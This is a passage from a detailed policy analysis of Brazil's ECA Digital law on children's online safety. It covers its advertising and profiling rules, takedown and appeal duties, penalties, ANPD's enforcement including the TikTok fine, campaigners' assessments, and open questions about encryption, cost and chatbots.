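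For the same reason, the ban on profiling children to target advertising does not cover recommendation systems. A video app may still use what a teenager watches to choose the next video. The epilogue of Alana's book says companies may not profile children to target "content and advertising", but an earlier chapter and Alana's leaflet mention only advertising, and the text of the law supports the narrower version.

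The controls on feeds are weaker. Companies must take reasonable measures against recommending the harms listed in article 6, and parental tools must let parents control personalised recommendations and switch them off (art. 17). So a feed can still be personalised by default until a family changes it. This is a significant gap because much of Isabella Henriques's case rested on business models that reward attention. The advertising ban should reduce the incentive to monitor children, as Alana's book argues, but a company still earns more from ordinary adverts if a child watches for longer.

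Articles 22 and 26 restrict the use of profiling to advertise to children, but they do not ban all advertising to children. A company can show a toy advert beside a cartoon without profiling the viewer, so campaigners who consider such adverts illegal still have to rely mainly on older consumer law. Article 23 bans platforms from paying for, or accepting payment to promote, material that shows children in an erotic or sexually suggestive way.

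### Removal, appeal and public reports

A company must remove content that violates a child's rights once a victim, a victim's representative, a prosecutor or a children's rights organisation reports it, even without a court order (art. 29). The report must identify the content and the person reporting it. Journalism and content under editorial control are exempt. *ECA Digital*, an explanatory guide from the Centro de Tecnologia e Sociedade at the law school FGV Direito Rio, classifies this as a "notice and takedown" rule.

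Platforms must notify whoever posted the material, give the reasons, disclose whether a person or a machine identified it, and allow an appeal (art. 30). They must also detect and punish abuse of the reporting system, including its use for censorship (arts. 32 and 33).

The industry note's strongest objection is to the scope of removal. It called for compulsory removal only of clearly illegal content, and pointed out that a post mentioning suicidal thoughts may be a cry for help that calls for support. Article 29 refers to the categories in article 6, which include some lawful material. The appeal helps, but only after the post has been removed, and the law sets no deadline for deciding it. The short list of people who can demand removal probably protects lawful posts better than the appeal does.

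The rules are stricter for content that appears to involve sexual abuse, exploitation, kidnapping or grooming. Any service available in Brazil, whether or not children are likely to use it, must remove such content when it detects it, report it to the authorities and preserve the evidence (art. 27).

Services with more than a million registered users under 18 in Brazil must publish reports in Portuguese every six months (art. 31). The reports cover complaints, moderation, efforts to identify children's accounts and the results of risk assessments. The FGV guide compares this with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which also requires independent audits, while article 31 does not. Because the threshold is based on registered minors, a platform with many children who signed up as adults might stay below it.

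The same article requires companies to give research institutions and journalists free access, for non-commercial use, to the data they need to study effects on children. The law leaves the criteria to regulations, so the value of this right depends heavily on those regulations.

### Who can punish a company

Article 35, paragraph 5, of the final law lets the regulator issue warnings and fines, but leaves suspensions and bans to the courts. The Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública also says that suspensions and bans are up to the courts. Stefani Vogel writes that only the courts can fine or suspend a company, which is wrong about fines.

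A warning can give a company up to 30 days to correct the problem. A fine can reach 10% of the corporate group's revenue in Brazil in its last financial year. If there is no revenue, the fine is between R$10 and R$1,000 per registered user. The article also sets a limit of R$50 million per infringement, but its wording leaves some doubt about whether this applies to both kinds of fine or only to the second. The difference could be very large for the largest platforms.

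A foreign company's Brazilian branch shares responsibility for paying fines, and the company must keep a legal representative in the country (art. 40). If a company ignores a suspension, internet providers can be ordered to block it. For five years, fines go to the national fund for children.

### A 13-year-old joins a short-video app

Suppose a 13-year-old girl wants an account on a short-video app. The app store on her phone has her age range, so it prompts one of her parents to approve the download. The app receives an age signal from the store and links her account to a parent's. The special rule on parental consent in data protection law covers only children under 12, so this link gives her parents a role they did not have before.

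A child's account starts with the strictest privacy settings. Strangers cannot freely message the child, the app restricts location sharing, and the supervision tools limit autoplay and notifications. The app can still recommend videos, such as football or make-up videos, based on what the child watches, unless the child or their parents use the controls to stop it. The company must take reasonable measures to keep the app from recommending self-harm or betting. Advertisers cannot use a profile to target the child, but they can still show adverts that match the video the child is watching.

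If a classmate posts a humiliating video of a child, the child or their parents can report it, and the company must take it down without a court order. The classmate gets an explanation and can appeal.

Suppose she borrows her older brother's phone, where he is logged in as an adult. The age signal is wrong and no parent receives a request, so her protection depends on the app's own checks. If the app has good reason to suspect that a minor is using the account, article 24 allows it to ask for confirmation of identity, which it may use only to verify age. The law therefore works best for families that have already set up a child's phone correctly, even though it was meant to relieve parents of that burden.

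### Alana's six recommendations

Alana sent the Senate's communication and digital law committee six recommendations in 2024. The final text follows most of them at least in part.

| Recommendation | Result | What the law contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger commitment against commercial exploitation | Met | A founding principle (art. 4) and bans on loot boxes and advertising profiles (arts. 20, 22, 26) |
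| Fewer legal grounds for processing children's data | Partly met | Limits on particular uses (arts. 7, 13, 26), but no shorter list of legal grounds |
| Balance between parental power and children's own rights | Partly met | Progressive autonomy (arts. 4, 17) and notice to children that monitoring is on (arts. 17, 19), but the same parental powers at every age |
| Duties toward children with disabilities | Partly met | A reference to disability law among the principles (art. 4), but no specific duty for companies |
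| High standards of transparency and responsibility | Met | Risk information, reasons for removals, public reports and a legal representative (arts. 16, 30, 31, 40) |
| Participation of children in digital governance, and of parents, educators and researchers in protecting them | Mostly left out | Data for researchers (art. 31) and public consultation on age checks (art. 11), but no role reserved for children |

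The law is most specific about duties that companies can show they have met, such as changing a setting or publishing a report. It is vaguer on disability and children's participation, where compliance would be harder to define.

In 2021 Alana and ITS Rio asked for rules on the work of child influencers. The Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública lists this as an open question, because the law does not deal directly with these children's working hours, their mental health or the use of their image. Article 23 stops platforms from paying for sexualised videos of a child, but the law sets no new limit on the hours a child can spend filming other content, such as toy reviews.

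## The law in force and Henriques's assessments, September 2025 to December 2026

ECA Digital took effect on 17 March 2026, six months after its publication. A few days earlier, Ricardo Horta of the Justice Ministry had told a meeting at the Senado Federal that several ministries and ANPD were working intensively on it. According to the law firm BMA, the government issued three decrees to implement the law on 18 March, the day after it took effect.

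The main one, Decree 12.880/2026, regulates the law and creates a national policy on protecting children online. It also marks out subjects for later regulation, according to a question-and-answer document from the Governo Federal. Many of those fell to ANPD, which the government had meanwhile converted from an authority into an agency with new posts. *Relatório Final* (Bialer, Bioni and colleagues, 2026) lists nine subjects that the law leaves to ANPD, including minimum standards for parental controls, ways of judging whether age checks work, researchers' access to data, and how far duties should vary between companies. Isabella Henriques was one of the seven members of Bialer's group, which worked for ANPD's advisory council from November 2025.

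### Age checks first

ANPD published preliminary guidance on age assurance in March 2026, along with a three-stage timetable. It would first monitor how app stores and operating systems introduced age checks, then issue detailed rules and revised procedures for penalties in the second half of 2026, and begin a full cycle of inspections in January 2027.

This timetable undid much of the government's haste, giving companies about fifteen months before full enforcement, longer than the twelve Congress originally allowed. The delay is defensible, because ANPD could hardly punish companies for missing standards it had not yet written. But it also meant that when a child joined a social network in April 2026, nobody was systematically checking whether the company respected the child's new rights.

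Age assurance was one of ANPD's priorities for the first phase, according to Jornal de Brasília's *ANPD começa a fiscalizar se empresas verificam idade de usuários online* (2026). On 10 June, the trade news site TeleSíntese reported in *ECA Digital* that the agency had started monitoring Apple, Google and Microsoft, which must pass age signals to apps. On 19 June, TeleSíntese's *ANPD inicia fiscalização de sites pornográficos para verificar controle de acesso* (2026) described a second operation covering 18 pornography platforms, which together receive 98% of Brazil's traffic to such sites.

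These are sensible places for a small regulator to start, since three companies and 18 sites account for a very large share of the problem. The app stores also face similar demands elsewhere. Bialer and colleagues compare Brazil's age signal with laws in California, Utah, Texas and Louisiana and a code in Singapore, and note that companies have already released tools for some of these places. Pornography is harder to regulate, because users who dislike an age check can move to a site outside the 18. The working group's report discusses this kind of evasion as one of the reactions to age checks.

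Other rules and guidance came slowly. In August, ANPD required platforms with more than a million underage users to publish reports on how they protect those users, according to Meio News's *ECA Digital*. Late that month, the agency had still not published its full guide to age assurance. A guide explaining which companies must comply with the law appeared in October, and Mozelli (2026), in *Nem apps para adultos escapam*, stressed that even apps meant for adults can fall under the law. That point concerns the law's loosely worded test of likely access.

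### The TikTok fine

On 25 August 2026 ANPD fined ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, R$153.7 million for mishandling children's data. It imposed the fine under the 2018 data protection law (LGPD) for past conduct it had been investigating since at least 2024. ANPD (2026) found five violations. TikTok had processed minors' data without a valid legal basis, both when they registered and when they watched its feed without an account. It had failed to prevent this in either case, and could not show that its protective measures worked. ANPD ordered TikTok to delete the data. ByteDance had ten working days to appeal to the agency's board.

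The TikTok fine shows that ANPD could already punish a large platform over children's data without ECA Digital, though commentators have credited the newer law with it. In November Luiz Claudio, who runs a cybersecurity company, wrote an opinion piece, *ECA Digital*, whose headline presents the fine and restrictions on Discord as the start of a new era. *LGPD e ECA Digital* (França, 2026) is more accurate in treating the two laws together. It cites suspended livestreams and banned accounts, alongside the fine, as signs that companies will face growing demands.

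The fine works out at about R$31 million per violation, which allows a rough comparison with the new penalties. If ECA Digital's limit of R$50 million per infringement applies to the largest companies, which its wording leaves unclear, five violations could cost at most R$250 million. That would be a bigger fine, but still too small to make much difference to the finances of a company like ByteDance.

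The compliance plan that ByteDance accepted probably matters more than the money. Accounts of under-16s will automatically get the strictest privacy settings, and only a parent or guardian can authorise a change. ECA Digital's rule on default settings covers everyone under 18 but lets children change the settings themselves. The plan's rule is therefore stricter for under-16s but adds nothing for those aged 16 and 17. ByteDance also promised stronger parental controls and tighter content filters.

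For people without an account, the plan takes a different approach:

- TikTok will show no advertising in Brazil and only videos suitable for all ages.
- Visitors cannot post, comment, send messages, follow anyone or watch livestreams.
- The app will personalise the feed very little and collect only basic data, such as language, region and device information.
- The experience is limited to 12 hours.

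Treating every anonymous visitor as a possible child is a good answer to the privacy objection to age checks, because TikTok then does not need to know visitors' ages. Adults lose some features unless they register, but nobody has to show a document to watch a video. The approach would not suit every service. For example, a messaging app would be useless to anonymous users if it disabled messages for them.

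ANPD's board approved the plan on condition that TikTok also meets ECA Digital's age-assurance requirements on the agency's timetable. These commitments are not yet evidence of what children see on the app.

### "A new chapter"

Henriques assessed the law in the preface to Instituto Alana's history of it, published in the month the law took effect. She signed the preface with Maria Mello and Alana's founder and president, Ana Lucia Villela. They write that the fight continues after ECA Digital, but in a new chapter where protection online becomes the rule instead of the exception. They also count the coalition as a success because it brought together families, specialists and politicians of different ideologies in a very polarised country.

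The preface is more critical of the industry. It describes a business that collects data on people's behaviour to target them with advertising and content, and to hold their attention for as long as possible. The three authors compare the internet to a shopping centre disguised as a public square, which children enter without minimum guarantees. They want a network that does not manipulate children or leave their lives "controlled by algorithms".

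By that standard the law is only partly a success, because its ban on profiling covers advertising but not recommendation feeds. The preface does not mention this gap or propose amendments, which is unsurprising in a book meant to celebrate the campaign. It argues that companies, governments, courts, schools, health professionals and universities should all share with families the work of protecting children. Henriques had for years made essentially the same argument for passing a law, and the preface applies it to carrying one out.

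The working group's report, finished in mid-2026, is more practical. The group asks ANPD's advisory council to keep permanent groups on children's protection, and asks ANPD to cooperate with the national councils that oversee judges and prosecutors. It reasons that only courts can suspend or ban a service, so the toughest penalties depend on judges who understand the law. It therefore recommends training judges, prosecutors and public defenders, and making ECA Digital compulsory in law degrees. It also suggests learning from the Procons, Brazil's consumer protection offices, which take complaints in hundreds of municipalities. A family whose child is being harassed online could then find help nearby.

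These recommendations do not bind ANPD. Seven people from different sectors agreed on them, so they are weaker evidence of Henriques's personal views than the preface is. Alana's interests are visible in places. One of its analysts, Emanuella Halfeld, assisted the group, and the report cites, as a good example, a course for legal professionals that Data Privacy Brasil developed with Alana's support. The advice on training judges is still sound.

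### Can the state enforce it?

Some of the law's supporters have expressed less confidence than is expressed in the preface. At a Chamber hearing on 25 June 2026, Karina Queiroz of Instituto TecKids said she feared that people would be discussing the same crimes a year later unless everyone worked together. Câmara dos Deputados' *Ativistas e gestores públicos apontam desafios para a implementação do ECA Digital* reports that the federal police were still setting up the national centre that will receive companies' reports of crimes against children.

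That centre will have a lot of work, according to Karoline Diniz, a federal police officer. The police already receive about 2,600 reports a day from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that passes on notices from companies operating in the United States. Those reports lead to about four police operations a day. The police received nearly a million of the reports in 2025, while Disque 100, Brazil's human rights hotline, received 37,000 complaints of child sexual abuse.

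Diniz presented the difference as a sign of under-reporting. Under-reporting may explain part of it, but a company's notice about a file is very different from a neighbour's phone call about a child, and many notices can concern the same material. The gap between 2,600 reports and four operations is more worrying. One operation can deal with many reports, but ECA Digital requires services available in Brazil to report abuse material to the authorities, so the number of reports will probably grow before the police have more staff to review them.

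For the first half of 2027, ANPD plans 15 inspections of privacy defaults and parental controls, and another 15 of measures to keep children away from unsuitable content. Thirty inspections could cover most of the services that Brazilian children use heavily, but not most of the apps and websites that fall under the law, so smaller companies will have little reason to expect to be inspected.

Responsibility is also spread across the government. Decree 12.880/2026 gives several ministries, ANPD and the national children's rights council seats on a coordinating committee. Machado da Costa (2026), in *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs*, reported that by September 2026 technology companies were worried that the Justice Ministry was encroaching on ANPD's authority. Companies have an interest in choosing their regulator, but conflicting instructions from two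 parts of the government would not help children either.

There is little evidence of the law's results. Renata Greco of Instituto Liberta, citing a report published by UNICEF, told the June hearing that one in five Brazilians aged 12 to 17 had suffered sexual exploitation or abuse involving technology within a single year. This includes grooming, sexual extortion and the sharing of images without consent. The law had been in force for only three months, so at least nine months of that year came before it. The figure is useful as a baseline, and repeating the survey in a few years would reveal much more. The platforms' reports will come sooner, but a rise in complaints could mean that harm is increasing or that reporting has become easier.

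### Privacy, cost and access to information

A week after President Lula signed ECA Digital, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights supported the law's aims in *How Brazil’s ECA Digital Can Protect Kids Without Compromising Encryption* (2025). But it criticised the law for making no exception for end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read messages. The centre warned that the rules could undermine encrypted messaging unless the regulator clarified them.

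The law can be read as protecting encryption. Services must remove and report abuse material when they detect it, and a company that cannot read messages will not detect much. The danger is that a regulator or judge treats the general duty to take "reasonable measures" as a duty to scan messages. The law's ban on mass surveillance weighs against that reading, but ANPD could settle the matter by stating clearly that no company has to weaken its encryption.

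Critics on the right and in the industry focused on cost. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), which supported the law, summarised their argument in a December presentation. They argued that compliance, or the risk of fines and bans, could push many services out of Brazil, especially small or foreign ones. This is a serious worry for a small game studio with few Brazilian players and no lawyer in the country, but the argument is much less convincing for Google or Meta, which can spread the cost over tens of millions of users. Whether the smaller companies stay will depend largely on ANPD's rules on how duties vary between companies.

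False claims about the law made these debates harder. In June 2026 Cris Tardáguila discussed the disinformation with the news outlet Brasil de Fato, in an interview headlined *ECA Digital*, drawing on monitoring by the fact-checking agency Lupa. According to the headline, an organised effort to spread fear was to blame. The people Bialer's group interviewed also raised the risk of disinformation about the law's scope. The interviews also covered genuine privacy concerns and technical ways to reduce them, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth.

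Teenagers' access to information is the most difficult of these issues for the law's supporters. In Alana's book, Oscar Vilhena Vieira argues that there is normally a presumption in favor of free expression when it conflicts with other rights, but that children's absolute priority under article 227 reverses this. He accepts that free expression protects even speech most people find repugnant, and thinks Congress was careful to reconcile it with children's priority.

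His argument works well when a child's safety conflicts with an adult's speech or a company's profits. It helps much less when two rights of the same child conflict, because Article 227 also gives adolescents rights to education, culture and freedom. For a 16-year-old looking for information about sexual health or an abusive father, absolute priority applies to both her protection and her access to that information, and a filter that blocks too much harms her. In such cases, how ANPD defines "unsuitable" content will matter more than the constitutional principle.

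### Chatbots and generative AI

The 2025 TIC Kids Online survey found that 65% of internet users aged 9 to 17, or roughly 16 million of about 24.5 million, had used generative AI. The figure includes everything from a single homework question to nightly conversations with a companion chatbot, so it doesn't measure how much harm the technology does.

ECA Digital has no separate rules for chatbots, but its definition of a digital product is broad enough to include them. A general chatbot is attractive to teenagers and easy to access, and it can pose a significant risk to their safety. The law mentions social interaction and large-scale sharing as signs of such a risk. These fit a social network better than a private conversation with a chatbot, but the law introduces them with "especially", so a product can pose that risk without them.

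The company must then take reasonable measures to keep its chatbot from encouraging self-harm or producing pornography for a minor, and the rules on default settings apply as they do to other products. The ban on using emotional analysis to target advertising at children could matter more for chatbots than for any other product, because a teenager may tell one how she feels. In 2021, Henriques raised a similar concern about talking dolls.

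Other provisions are hard to apply to chatbots. The notice-and-removal rules are written for posts that other people can see, while a chatbot's harmful answer may exist only in one child's conversation. Parents can ask for tools that identify the adults their child is talking to, but these might not list a chatbot, even if the child confides in it more than in anyone else. It is also unclear whether the limits on features that prolong use cover a chatbot that asks another question whenever a child tries to end the conversation.

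Generative AI came up in the working group's interviews together with the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious risk before the evidence is complete. ANPD could apply that principle through guidance on design and age checks without waiting for a new law. A general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies.
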